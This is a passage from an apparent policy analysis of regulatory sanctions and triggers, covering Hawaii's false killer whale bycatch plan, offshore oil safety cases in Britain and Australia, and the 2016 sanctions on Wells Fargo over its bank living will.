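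### The false killer whale plan in Hawaii

False killer whales are large dolphins that sometimes get hooked on the deep longlines Hawaii's fleet sets, mainly for bigeye tuna. The stock had qualified for a team since 2004, but NMFS told GAO that it lacked the money to form one.

NMFS finally appointed a team on January 19, 2010. According to NOAA Fisheries' *False Killer Whale Take Reduction*, the team met four times and submitted a consensus draft on July 19, exactly on schedule. NMFS then took a year to publish a proposed rule, although the Act allows only 60 days, and issued the final rule in November 2012. The current team has 28 members: nine scientists, seven representatives of the longline industry, five people from conservation groups, and seven from government and fishery management bodies.

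Under the plan, NMFS closes the Southern Exclusion Zone to deep-set longlining if observers on the boats record a set number of false killer whale deaths or serious injuries in one year within US waters around Hawaii. The zone covers 112,575 square nautical miles, according to Environment Hawai‘i's *Bigeye Longliners Hit Limit on False Killer Whale Interactions, Again*, which makes it somewhat larger than Germany. The closure is an intermediate sanction because the boats can still fish elsewhere.

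The trigger was originally two whales killed or seriously injured. NMFS first closed the zone in July 2018. It had reopened by January 2019, when the fleet killed one whale and seriously injured another, and NMFS closed it again on February 22 (NMFS, 2019). NOAA Fisheries (2019) recorded two more false killer whales hooked by mid-April outside US waters, where they do not count towards the trigger.

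The second closure did not end automatically at the new year. The zone could reopen after two years without any observed death or serious injury in US waters. NMFS (2019) told permit holders in a letter that it could also reopen the zone if, after consulting the team and weighing all the circumstances, it decided that reopening was warranted. NMFS thus had some discretion over ending a closure that had been close to automatic. It reopened the zone in August 2020, before two years had passed.

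The regional fishery council, an ally of the industry, approved measures meant to reopen the zone and keep it from ever closing again, according to Environment Hawai‘i's *Council Seeks to Quickly Reopen Area Closed Due to Whale Takes*. The council's scientific committee pointed out that observers had recorded only three deaths in about 50 incidents since 2013. NMFS had classed two-thirds of the incidents as serious injuries, meaning that the whale would more likely than not die, and these count the same as deaths. The council had a fair point that a predicted death is less certain than an observed one, but a whale that swims off with a hook in its throat may die unseen, so counting only observed deaths would miss many.

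Conservationists could complain that the closures did not stop the harm. Environment Hawai‘i's *Hawai‘i Longliners Continue to Hook False Killer Whales in Federal Waters* reports further hookings after the second closure. Closing a zone may move the boats to other waters where the whales also feed.

In December 2020 NMFS's *Pacific Island Pelagic Fisheries; False Killer Whale Take Reduction Plan* (2020) raised the trigger to four. In 2021 observers recorded four deaths or serious injuries, the last on November 19. The second, on March 26, would have met the old trigger. NMFS's *False Killer Whale Take Reduction Plan* (2022) announced in March 2022 that the fleet had reached the new trigger, but the agency's list of actions under the plan shows no closure after 2019. Even under an automatic rule, somebody has to examine each injury and publish the total, and a penalty that applies within a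 calendar year is much weaker if this takes months.

### What a trigger adds

NMFS already had a discretionary power to act in an emergency. When bycatch does serious and immediate harm to a stock, or probably will, the Act requires the agency to issue emergency regulations, which can last 180 days and sometimes 90 more. But an official must first find that the harm meets this standard, and fishers, whose income then depends on the finding, can dispute it.

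With a trigger, the team and the agency agree on the number that will lead to a closure before anyone knows whether the fleet will reach it. Officials then only have to count. In terms of the earlier model, the regulator becomes much more likely to act on what it has detected. The closure should also be easier to defend in court. MSHA lost the Knight Hawk case because a judge distrusted its survey of the mine's airflow, whereas a fleet that has accepted a trigger of two can only dispute the count.

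The weakness is that the count depends on observers, who sail on only some of the trips. If they cover one trip in five, two observed deaths suggest about ten in the whole fleet, but that estimate depends heavily on chance. If the fleet kills ten whales in a year and observers have a one-in-five chance of seeing each death, the chance that they see at least two is about 62 percent. If the fleet kills only five, the chance of a closure is still 26 percent.

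If the agency then halves the observer coverage, the chance of detecting two of the ten deaths falls to 26 percent, although the fleet is doing as much harm as before. Lowering the trigger to one would bring the chance of a closure back to about 65 percent. The Hawaii plan allows this kind of adjustment. In 2024 NMFS lowered the trigger from four to three because observer coverage had changed, as NOAA Fisheries' *Trigger Change for Hawaiian Islands Southern Exclusion Zone* explains.

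If a trigger were a fixed number with no such adjustment, a fleet would benefit from having fewer observers. This could happen because coverage depends on budgets. In 2008 the agency had observers in only about half of all fisheries. According to the trade news site SeafoodSource, a later GAO report again criticized thin coverage and found that the agency's plan for reducing bycatch had no measurable goals.

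### Right whales and the lobster fishery

North Atlantic right whales become entangled in the ropes of lobster and crab traps. According to NMFS's *Take Reduction Teams (TRTs)*, the team for large Atlantic whales reported in February 1997 without agreeing on every part of a plan, so NMFS developed the final version. By the time of McDonald's thesis, the team had 82 members and alternates and had never reached consensus. NMFS had amended the plan 28 times, and the plan had led to five lawsuits.

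In 2021 NMFS issued a rule that tightened the plan again. In an assessment under the Endangered Species Act, it also concluded that the lobster and crab fisheries would not jeopardize the species, although it projected that they could kill nearly three whales a year in the near future. Conservation groups sued. In July 2022 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the assessment and the new rule broke the law, and he later gave the agency until December 2024 to write a better rule.

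Congress intervened first, declaring in a December 2022 spending act that the 2021 rule was sufficient for the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries until December 31, 2028. It told NMFS to have new regulations ready by then.

Lobster fishers say the agency was holding them responsible for deaths it could not trace to their gear, when ships and Canadian fisheries also kill right whales. McDonald notes that in a large fishery each fisher may rarely encounter such an animal, so protective measures are expensive and unpopular. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit agreed with the fishers that NMFS was wrong to assume the worst case for the whales when it was uncertain.

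The conservationists base their case on how low the limit is. If the fisheries killed three whales a year, they would kill eighteen over the six-year suspension, while a limit of 0.9 a year would allow about five from all human causes combined. The conservationists can also reply that deaths are hard to trace to one fishery because few people see the entanglements, and that this difficulty is not evidence that the fishery is harmless.

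Both sides are partly right about the evidence. The agency had to rely heavily on assumptions, but waiting for proof is dangerous when a population of a few hundred can hardly withstand the loss of a single animal. A trigger like Hawaii's would do little to resolve this. The fishery is so large that McDonald considers it impractical to monitor compliance with observers, and any trigger would have to be set at one observed death, when observers would probably miss the deaths that occurred.

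The suspension resembles the assurances that landowners receive with a habitat permit, except that Congress made the promise and it covers a plan that a court had already found inadequate. Until the end of 2028, the suspension also makes it much less risky for fishers to refuse a stricter draft in the team, because NMFS cannot readily impose one in its place. Fishers therefore have less reason to offer anything, although what they learn before then could still affect the next rule.

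### How well the plans have worked

GAO identified 30 stocks that met the legal test for a team in 2008, and NMFS had set up six teams that covered 16 of them. NMFS said its data were outdated or incomplete for eight of the other 14. Of the remaining six, four lost few or no animals to fishing, one was growing, and one was Hawaii's false killer whale. NMFS knew little about whether boats were following the plans in force, so if whales kept dying, it could not tell whether the rules were ineffective or fishers were ignoring them.

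In *Evaluating the efficacy of environmental legislation*, McDonald, Lewison and Read (2016) used the government's stock assessments to rank five plans covering 15 stocks. They found that the successful plans had simple rules that most fishers followed. The unsuccessful ones were in the northeastern United States and had complex rules that many fishers ignored, and some covered very small stocks.

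The thesis behind that article covers 17 stocks and gives scores for each plan. A stock scored 2 if bycatch fell below a tenth of the limit and stayed there, 1 if it stayed below the limit, and 0 otherwise. McDonald also calculated how far bycatch was from the limit in an average year. The table shows the averages for each plan, with ranges where it was unclear which stock some of the dead dolphins belonged to.

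| Plan | Average score (0 to 2) | Average bycatch compared with the limit | Team size, with alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenose dolphin | 1.50 to 1.75 | 51% to 89% below | 46 |
| Pacific offshore whales and dolphins | 1.20 | 51% below | 17 |
| Atlantic pelagic longline | 0.50 | 51% below | 26 |
| Atlantic large whales | 0.33 | 50% above | 82 |
| Harbor porpoise | 0 | 13% below | 42 |

These scores show which stocks met the legal target, but not how much the plans contributed. The five stocks with the best margins were all below their limits when their teams formed, so those teams had an easier job. The scores also aren't compared with those of similar stocks that had no plan. McDonald suggests that large teams do worse, and the whale team fits this, but the bottlenose team was the second largest and did best. Only two of the plans were in the northeast, so the effect of the region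 can't be separated from whatever else those two had in common. Read, one of the article's authors, sits on the false killer whale team, whose plan was too new to rank.

Other researchers are somewhat more positive. *The Marine Mammal Protection Act at 40*, a review of the Act's first four decades, describes the plans as largely successful in reducing bycatch, although NMFS had not prepared them for every stock at risk. *Comparing stakeholder perceptions with empirical outcomes from negotiated rulemaking policies* (2016) found that team members' rankings of the results were comparable with the measured rankings for three of the five plans.

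Compliance is the most convincing explanation for the differences. Two of the plans require pingers, small devices that make noise to keep animals away from nets. Used properly, they can cut harbor porpoise bycatch by more than 90 percent. In California's drift gillnet fishery, more than 99 percent of the observed sets between 1998 and 2009 used them correctly. Observers covered about a fifth of the fishing there, and officials boarded at least half of the boats that could not carry an observer. In the Gulf of Maine, only 41 percent of observed hauls complied in 2010 and 2011. Both places had the same device, so the poor results in the northeast probably had more to do with how people used it.

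In 2010 NMFS threatened to close large areas to the northeastern fleet indefinitely if porpoise bycatch exceeded a set rate for two years running. *Behavioral responses to competing incentives and disincentives* (Bisack and Clay, 2021) tested whether the threat worked. Compliance with pinger rules had ranged from 10 to 77 percent across areas between 1999 and 2007, and by 2012 it had reached 79 percent of observed nets. But a new system of fishing cooperatives had also started in 2010, and about 55 percent of the fleet joined. The two researchers, who work for NMFS, used observers' records to compare boats with all their pingers, boats missing one and boats missing several.

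Fishers whose boats were missing several pingers responded to the threat of closure, and membership of a cooperative made no significant difference. This is some of the best evidence that a believable intermediate sanction changes behavior, though a comparison of one fleet before and after 2010 cannot rule out other causes. The result is a little surprising because the closure would have punished everybody, and one boat's pingers hardly affect the fleet's total. Fishers also did not seem keen to police each other. In focus groups, 57 percent said they would do nothing if they saw somebody else break a rule.

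Boats with low and inconsistent observer coverage were more likely to break the rules, even though the observers do not report violations to enforcement officers. Bisack and Clay suggest that adding observers may be more cost-effective than increasing enforcement.

Boats missing a single pinger did not respond to the threat. Fishers explained that the last pinger on a string of nets has no net behind it to weigh it down, so it swings wildly as it leaves the water and sometimes hits a crew member on the head. They left it off for safety and accepted that this broke the rule.

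## Offshore oil and gas safety cases in Britain and Australia

In their plans, mine operators, landowners and fishing teams mostly describe what they will do. Offshore oil and gas operators in Britain and Australia must also argue, in a document called a safety case, that their precautions make the installation safe enough. A regulator must accept the safety case before they can start production. Britain adopted this system after the deadliest accident in the history of offshore oil.

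### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. A metal plate covered the gap but did not seal it. Gas leaked and exploded. Two connected platforms kept pumping oil, which fed the fire, and the heat burst the large gas pipelines that met at Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 people.

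Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. Much of his criticism concerned Occidental. Its permit-to-work system, the paperwork meant to stop people from using equipment under repair, had broken down without managers noticing. He also faulted the government.

The Department of Energy both promoted oil production and policed safety. It had detailed rules on matters such as firefighting equipment, and a small team of inspectors checked platforms against them. An inspector had visited Piper Alpha the month before the fire without discovering how badly the permit system worked. Cullen considered such inspections too superficial to test how a company managed safety. The rules also did not require Occidental to work out systematically what a large gas fire would do to the whole platform and whether people could escape.

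Cullen recommended that operators do this work themselves and submit the results as a safety case. Owners of large chemical plants on land already had a similar duty. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. In 1991 it gave responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator, and the first safety case rules took effect in 1993. Operators of existing platforms had until November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted, so the government did not have to halt North Sea production in the meantime.

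### The British procedure

The current rules are in the UK Government's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. For oil and gas, the Health and Safety Executive and a government minister jointly review safety cases. A new production platform goes through these steps.

1. The operator sends the reviewers a description of the design early enough to take account of their comments, for which they have up to three months.
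2. Before finishing the design, the operator sets up a verification scheme. An independent verifier examines the parts of the platform that could cause a major accident if they failed, or that exist to prevent one. These include computer programs.
3. At least six months before starting production, the operator submits its safety case. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how serious each accident would be, and chosen suitable measures to control the risk. It must also show that the company's management system and audits are adequate.
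4. The reviewers decide whether to accept the case. The operator may not run the platform until they do.
5. The operator must then follow the procedures in the case, and commits an offense if it does not.
6. The operator thoroughly reviews the case at least every five years and sends the reviewers a summary. It needs their acceptance for any material change.

An operator has a defense for departing from its safety case if following it would have been worse for people's safety and there was no time to revise it.

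The operator chooses the verifier, which raises a concern similar to Coglianese and Lazer's objection to auditors whom the client selects and pays. The British rules reduce the risk of bias but do not remove it. Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for, and the operator must record any reservations they express about the scheme. The operator must also consider the verifier's reports before declaring, in a statement that accompanies the safety case, that its list of critical equipment and its maintenance arrangements are suitable.

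If the reviewers doubt an accepted case, they can order the operator to revise it, explaining why and allowing at least 28 days. If they do not accept the revision, they can suspend the whole case, and the platform must stop operating until they lift the suspension. They can also prohibit operation when they think the measures in a case fall short of what the law requires. An accepted case has no expiry date. The operator must review its own argument every five years, but the platform can keep operating without a new decision from the reviewers.

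The central test in British safety law is whether the operator has reduced a risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The court did not set a ratio, but a precaution that costs slightly more than its benefit is still compulsory, while one that costs a hundred times more is probably not.

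### One hazard, from claim to challenge

Suppose a platform's crane lifts heavy containers over a high-pressure gas pipe. The operator claims that it has reduced the risk of a fire from a falling container to as low as reasonably practicable.

The crane makes 500 lifts over the pipe each year. Industry records suggest that cranes drop one load in 50,000, so the operator expects 0.01 drops a year. Its engineers calculate that one falling container in five would break the pipe and that one leak in ten would catch fire. The chance of a fire each year is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one in 5,000. If a fire would kill ten people, the operator expects 0.04 deaths over the platform's remaining 20 years.

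A steel cover for the pipe would cost £500,000 and prevent nearly all of these deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the cover's benefit is about £80,000. The operator argues that the cost, at more than six times the benefit, is grossly disproportionate.

| Part of the argument | What the operator writes | What the assessor can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Whether the operator considered cheaper measures, such as moving the loads by another route |
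| Evidence | Cranes drop one load in 50,000 | Whether the records come from similar cranes in similar weather |
| Assumption | This crane's wire is in normal condition | Whether recent inspections support that |
| Calculation | Multiply the three chances together | Whether one event, such as a storm, could both cause a drop and make a fire more likely |

The assumption about the wire matters most. If salt water has corroded it and the crane is ten times as likely to drop a load, the cover is worth £800,000 and the operator has to fit it or find something better. An inspector who looks at the wire might be able to tell which figure is right, but an assessor who only reads the safety case cannot, because the arithmetic would look just as careful either way.

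In *Assessment findings* (2021), Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, commented on a safety case that Woodside Energy wrote for the Northern Endeavour, a floating oil production vessel. On dropped objects, the assessor noted that Woodside's description of its permit-to-work system did not specifically mention lifting, but considered the description adequate because it covered all normal activities near the vessel. That is a reasonable reading of the text, though a general promise to control all work does not show that crews control each lift.

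### How the Australian regulator can withdraw acceptance

Under the Australian Government's *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024), the regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), has 90 days to decide on a new safety case or tell the operator that it needs longer. It must give the operator a reasonable chance to improve and resubmit a case before rejecting it. It can also accept a case subject to conditions, or for only some stages of a facility's life. NOPSEMA's *Offshore petroleum safety case approvals* (2023) explains that the operator must consult workers effectively when it writes or revises the case.

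NOPSEMA can withdraw its acceptance of a safety case if the operator has broken the workplace safety provisions of the offshore petroleum law, disobeyed an inspector's notice or failed to revise it when required. It can also do so after rejecting a revised case.

1. NOPSEMA gives the operator at least 30 days' written notice that it intends to withdraw acceptance, with its reasons. It can send copies to other people, such as the facility's owner.
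2. The operator and anyone else who received the notice can respond in writing by a stated date.
3. NOPSEMA must consider these responses and anything the operator has done to fix the problem or stop it from happening again.
4. If NOPSEMA goes ahead, it gives the operator its reasons and the date on which the withdrawal takes effect. To operate the facility again, the operator has to write a new safety case and start the assessment from the beginning.

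NOPSEMA can act on new evidence of danger in two stages, although the grounds for withdrawal do not expressly include such evidence. It first requests a revised safety case, giving its reasons. The operator has 21 days to object, and must comply if NOPSEMA upholds the request. If the operator refuses, or the revision is not good enough, NOPSEMA can withdraw acceptance. An operator can therefore lose its acceptance even if it has fully complied with the original case.

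Unlike American landowners covered by the No Surprises promise, an Australian operator must revise its safety case at its own expense if new technical knowledge makes the case inadequate or if the risk to people has significantly increased. Even when it follows an accepted case, the operator must still meet its general legal duties to keep people safe. Operators have accepted these terms and continued to invest, although an oil company that wants a particular gas field has fewer alternatives than a landowner who can choose not to write a plan.

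The operator must also submit a revised case every five years. If NOPSEMA rejects the revision, the old case stays in force rather than lapsing, and NOPSEMA then has to decide whether to begin the withdrawal procedure.

### How often NOPSEMA refuses and threatens

In September 2023, a crane wire failed on a support vessel off Western Australia, causing a near miss. NOPSEMA concluded that the operator had not taken all reasonably practicable steps to keep people safe, and gave notice that it intended to withdraw its acceptance of the vessel's safety case.

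NOPSEMA has rarely revoked its approval of a safety case. Its *Annual Tables 2026* (2026) lists the formal actions it took over workplace safety between January 2017 and March 2026.

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Improvement notice, which orders the operator to fix a problem | 86 |
| General direction | 25 |
| Prohibition notice, which stops a dangerous activity | 12 |
| Request for a revised safety case | 11 |
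| Notice of intention to withdraw acceptance | 3 |
| Brief for prosecutors | 2 |

The tables include no figure for completed withdrawals, and it is unclear whether any of the three notices led to one. There is therefore no confirmed Australian revocation to compare with Knight Hawk.

Refusals are much more common. NOPSEMA accepted 86 percent of the 14 new safety cases it finished assessing in 2025 and 82 percent of the 99 revisions, according to its *Quarterly Tables 2025*. It did not accept the other two new cases and about 18 revisions. The later annual tables show 94 completed revisions, so the share of revisions accepted may have changed, but an approval rate between 80 and 90 percent suggests that assessors do not approve safety cases automatically.

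Each rejected revision also gives NOPSEMA a legal ground for withdrawing its acceptance of a safety case. It had about 18 such grounds in 2025 alone, but issued only three notices of intention to withdraw in more than nine years. Part of this gap is reasonable, because a rejection doesn't always justify withdrawal. An operator may submit a revision to add equipment or take on a new kind of work, and if NOPSEMA rejects it, the facility keeps operating under its existing case, which is still sound.

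The numbers fit the pattern of the enforcement pyramid, with many mild sanctions and few severe ones. It is less clear whether the mild ones are frequent enough. Improvement notices fell from 25 in 2017 to 8 in 2025, while safety inspections fell only from 93 to 83, so NOPSEMA went from issuing about 27 notices per hundred inspections to about 10. Operators may be behaving better, or inspectors may have become more inclined to settle matters informally, but the figures do not show which.

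Withdrawal is also too slow for an emergency, since the operator gets at least 30 days' notice. According to NOPSEMA's *Published directions and notices*, the regulator uses a prohibition notice if an inspector finds an immediate threat to somebody's health or safety. The rarity of withdrawals therefore does not mean that NOPSEMA is unwilling to stop production.

A small company, Northern Oil & Gas Australia, bought the Northern Endeavour from Woodside to extend the vessel's working life. The company hired Upstream Production Solutions to operate the vessel and hold the safety case (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2022). Over the next three years, problems including faulty subsea valves and the temporary closure of the helicopter deck interrupted production. In July 2019 NOPSEMA ordered production to stop immediately because of structural corrosion (Oil & Gas Journal, *NOPSEMA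 orders shut down of Northern Endeavour FPSO*).

The owner went into liquidation in February 2020. The Australian government took over the vessel and later imposed a levy on the offshore industry to pay for removing it. NOPSEMA was willing to shut down a facility that was its owner's main source of income, which should make other operators take the regulator seriously. But an owner with few other assets could not lose much more than the vessel.

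### Montara

Australia already required safety cases when a well blew out at the Montara oil field in the Timor Sea on August 21, 2009. All 69 workers escaped, but oil and gas poured into the sea for more than ten weeks.

A commission of inquiry under David Borthwick, a former senior civil servant, found that the operator, PTTEP Australasia, had not properly sealed the bottom of the well with cement or tested the seal. It had also fitted only one of the two caps it had planned to fit higher up. The operator's plans described barriers that did not exist or that nobody had checked.

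NOPSEMA's predecessor reviewed the rig's safety case, but it was not then responsible for the integrity of wells and had no authority over the greatest danger to everyone on board, the well beneath them. The Northern Territory's resources department approved the plans for the well and, in the commission's view, scrutinized them far too lightly.

The Montara well was under plan delegation, and nobody independent checked that the work matched the approved plan. Defenders of safety cases can fairly say that Montara also exposed a gap between two regulators, but a safety case regulator that skipped the same check could have missed the same faults. The government responded by moving responsibility for wells to the safety regulator in 2011. It added environmental management the next year and renamed the agency NOPSEMA.

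### Whether safety cases have reduced accidents

Oil and gas leaks are the obvious measure of whether the reform made British platforms safer, because they are far more common than disasters and a large leak is the first step toward another Piper Alpha. Reported leaks fell considerably over the two decades after the reform, but no comparable figures exist for the years before it. The Health and Safety Executive began its detailed database only in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, a few months before the safety case rules took effect.

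Even good data from earlier years would not isolate the effect of safety cases. Britain changed its regulator at about the same time and introduced new rules on fires, explosions and emergency valves. Companies had just seen a competitor's platform burn, which gave them their own reasons to spend more on safety. Later, many fields aged and produced less, and the industry ran campaigns to reduce leaks.

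The lack of another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha also proves little, for the same reason Knight Hawk's clean record does. Even if the chance of such a disaster were one in 25 each year, there would be about a 26 percent chance of having none in the 33 years since 1993.

In Australia, the number of leaks has changed considerably while the basic system has stayed the same. NOPSEMA recorded 68 gas leaks of 1 to 300 kilograms in 2017–2019 and 30 in 2023–2025. Between the same periods, spills of 80 to 12,500 liters of petroleum liquids rose from 16 to 35. Offshore staff worked between 41 and 42 million hours in each period, and operators had to have an accepted safety case throughout. A researcher could conclude that the system was improving or getting worse, depending on whether they looked only at gas or only at liquids.

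NOPSEMA's *Australia's Offshore Energy Industry Performance Report 2025* compares Australia with eight other countries. Australia has a lower rate of major injuries than their average, but a higher rate of injuries that keep people off work for more than three days. The comparison is rough because countries use different thresholds. Britain, for example, counts only injuries that keep people off work for more than seven days. The comparison is also a poor test of safety cases, because most offshore injuries come from hitting something, being hit, strain or falls, and the formal risk assessment in an Australian safety case covers only major accidents.

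### Safety cases as paperwork

The Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, is the best-known criticism of how people use safety cases. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, wrote it after investigating a military air crash for the British government. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft had caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board.

Fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades and should have been identified in the safety case completed in 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had written the case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and that the ministry and QinetiQ had failed to scrutinize the work properly. He concluded that people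 had treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise because they assumed an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway.

The Ministry of Defence was both the customer and the body that accepted the safety case, so the Nimrod lacked the outside regulator that an oil platform has. The failure is still relevant to regulators because QinetiQ's involvement made the case look independently checked when it was not. The assumption that the aircraft was safe, which resembles the argument from a clean record in Knight Hawk, made people less inclined to look for a hazard that was there.

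Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more basic objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification and regulation. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion and explain away the rest. This confirmation bias affects honest engineers as well as companies with money at stake. Leveson thought engineers should instead try to show how the system could become unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

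In the crane example, an engineer who wants to avoid a £500,000 steel cover will probably accept the industry's drop rate without much thought. If the same figure supported buying the cover, the engineer might ask whether it applied to this crane.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind writers to look for danger. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which writers search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. For the crane, "the wire may have corroded" would be a defeater, and the operator would need a recent inspection to answer it.

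In the most recent defense of safety cases, Feakins and colleagues (2026) accept much of the criticism and rely on starting the case during design, when engineers can still change the system cheaply. Britain's early design notification serves this purpose, and Australia has required one since June 2025. Leveson's complaint about the lack of evidence still stands, though it applies to most ways of regulating rare disasters, including the detailed rules that safety cases replaced in the North Sea.

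These replies work better against honest bias than against a drafter who gains by leaving something out. A company that doesn't want to buy the cover can list ten harmless defeaters and omit the corroded wire. The regulator then needs its own source of evidence. In its 2025 performance report, NOPSEMA says that serious incidents rarely result from a single technical failure and usually arise from weak systems, leadership and safety culture. This is informed opinion, based on NOPSEMA's own investigations of the industry it oversees, and not a test of the method. But a company can hide these weaknesses most easily in a well-written document, and inspectors have a better chance of finding them on board. NOPSEMA made 83 safety inspections and accepted 93 safety cases in 2025.

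## Bank resolution plans and bank-written risk models

Australia's offshore regulator could stop production on the Northern Endeavour without endangering other oil companies. Closing a very large bank is riskier, because other banks have lent it money and frightened depositors may withdraw their savings from other banks too. American law therefore gives bank regulators a series of smaller penalties. In 2016 they imposed one on Wells Fargo because it had not written an adequate plan for its own failure.

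### How a living will works

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008 with no plan for an orderly closure, and the resulting disorder spread through the world's financial markets. Congress responded with section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires large banks to write resolution plans, usually called living wills. Each plan explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly without setting off a wider crisis. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, reviews the plan along with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks.

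The Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2019) defines an orderly resolution as one that takes a reasonable time and substantially reduces the risk of serious harm to U.S. financial stability. This standard is much vaguer than a limit on porpoise deaths, and nobody can measure it while the bank is healthy.

A living will is a looser arrangement than a mine's roof plan, because a bank does not need an approved one to do business and a bankruptcy court does not have to follow it. The plan stands unless both agencies find that it is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* sets out the steps after that finding.

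1. The agencies tell the bank what is wrong with the plan.
2. The bank submits a revised plan by a date that the agencies set. It must include any changes to the bank's business or structure that the plan needs in order to work.
3. If the bank misses the date or the revision is inadequate, the agencies may together impose stricter rules on capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), on borrowing, or on liquidity (cash and assets that the bank can sell quickly). They may instead restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations.
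4. If the bank still has no adequate plan two years later, the agencies may together order it to sell parts of its business, after consulting a council of senior financial regulators.

The penalties in the third step do not include closing the bank. They end on the day the agencies jointly accept a revised plan, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan*.

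### The 2016 round

The largest banks filed their first living wills in 2012. In August 2014 the FDIC declared eleven of them not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the legal steps did not start. The first joint findings came on April 13, 2016, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) gives the results for eight banks.

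| Bank | Did the FDIC reject the plan? | Did the Federal Reserve reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Yes | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | Yes | No |
| Morgan Stanley | No | Yes |
| Citigroup | No | No |

The five banks in the first row had until October 1 to fix their plans or risk sanctions. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also had to address weaknesses in their plans, but they did not face the same threat because there was no joint finding against them.

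In its resubmission, Wells Fargo listed three deficiencies. The first concerned who inside the bank was responsible for the plan. The second concerned shared services, such as computer systems that one subsidiary runs for the others and that might stop if the parent failed. The third concerned the bank's criteria for simplifying its many legal entities so that they could be separated in a bankruptcy.

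On December 13 the agencies cleared the other four banks but decided that Wells Fargo had fixed only the first of these problems. According to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*, the agencies criticized much of the bank's approach to simplifying its legal structure as just a few sentences of aspirational guidance. The Los Angeles Times' *Feds slap restrictions on Wells Fargo after finding bank unprepared* (2016) reports that in one place the bank had promised only "additional research" and "further assessment".

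The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. The bank had to submit another revision by March 31, 2017. If that revision also failed, the agencies would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 30, 2016 level, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). After two years, they could order the bank to sell assets.

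The agencies found that Wells Fargo's March revision fixed the deficiencies, and they lifted the restrictions on April 24, a little over four months after imposing them (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017).

The restrictions probably cost Wells Fargo little, since most of its business was in the United States and it could continue all its existing activities. The next steps would have cost it more, and the bank had good reason to believe the agencies would take them because they had already taken the first. The other four banks fixed their deficiencies before facing any sanction, which suggests that the threat was enough to make them act.

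Wells Fargo also had other reasons to please its regulators, who had fined it three months earlier because employees had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. CNN (2016) reported that officials said the sanctions over its resolution plan had nothing to do with that scandal, but the scandal may still have made the bank more cooperative. The agencies could judge only whether the bank had written a better plan, not whether the plan would work.

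### Why the agencies could use these sanctions

Wells Fargo was one of the four largest banks in the country. Closing it would have cut off millions of depositors and borrowers, and the agencies had just found that nobody had a credible plan for doing so safely. A threat of closure is least believable against the banks with the worst living wills, because they are the most dangerous to close.

Regulators can realistically impose a ban on new acquisitions because it takes nothing away from existing customers and the bank can end it by writing a better plan. The ban also limits the bank's growth, and a bank becomes harder to wind down as it grows.

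In February 2018, the Federal Reserve used other powers to impose a much harsher limit on Wells Fargo. Because of the accounts scandal and weak risk management, it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. It lifted the cap in June 2025. So a regulator can keep a serious penalty on a very large bank for more than seven years without causing a panic, although the length of the cap also suggests that even a costly penalty may not produce quick repairs.

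The agencies have never ordered a bank to sell assets over its living will. A forced sale would be more disruptive than a growth limit, and they might hesitate to order one, as other regulators hesitate to revoke approval.

### Two agencies that have to agree

In June 2024 the agencies announced that they had found weaknesses in how four banks' 2023 plans handled derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A failing bank may have to close out a vast number of these contracts, and the agencies doubted that the four banks could reliably calculate how much money this would take.

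The FDIC found Citigroup's plan not credible, while the Federal Reserve found only a "shortcoming", a lesser fault that does not start the steps toward sanctions. Without a joint finding, the milder view prevailed, and Citigroup had to fix the problem in its next plan, due in July 2025. The FDIC and Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) says that all four banks have now satisfactorily fixed the problems in their plans.

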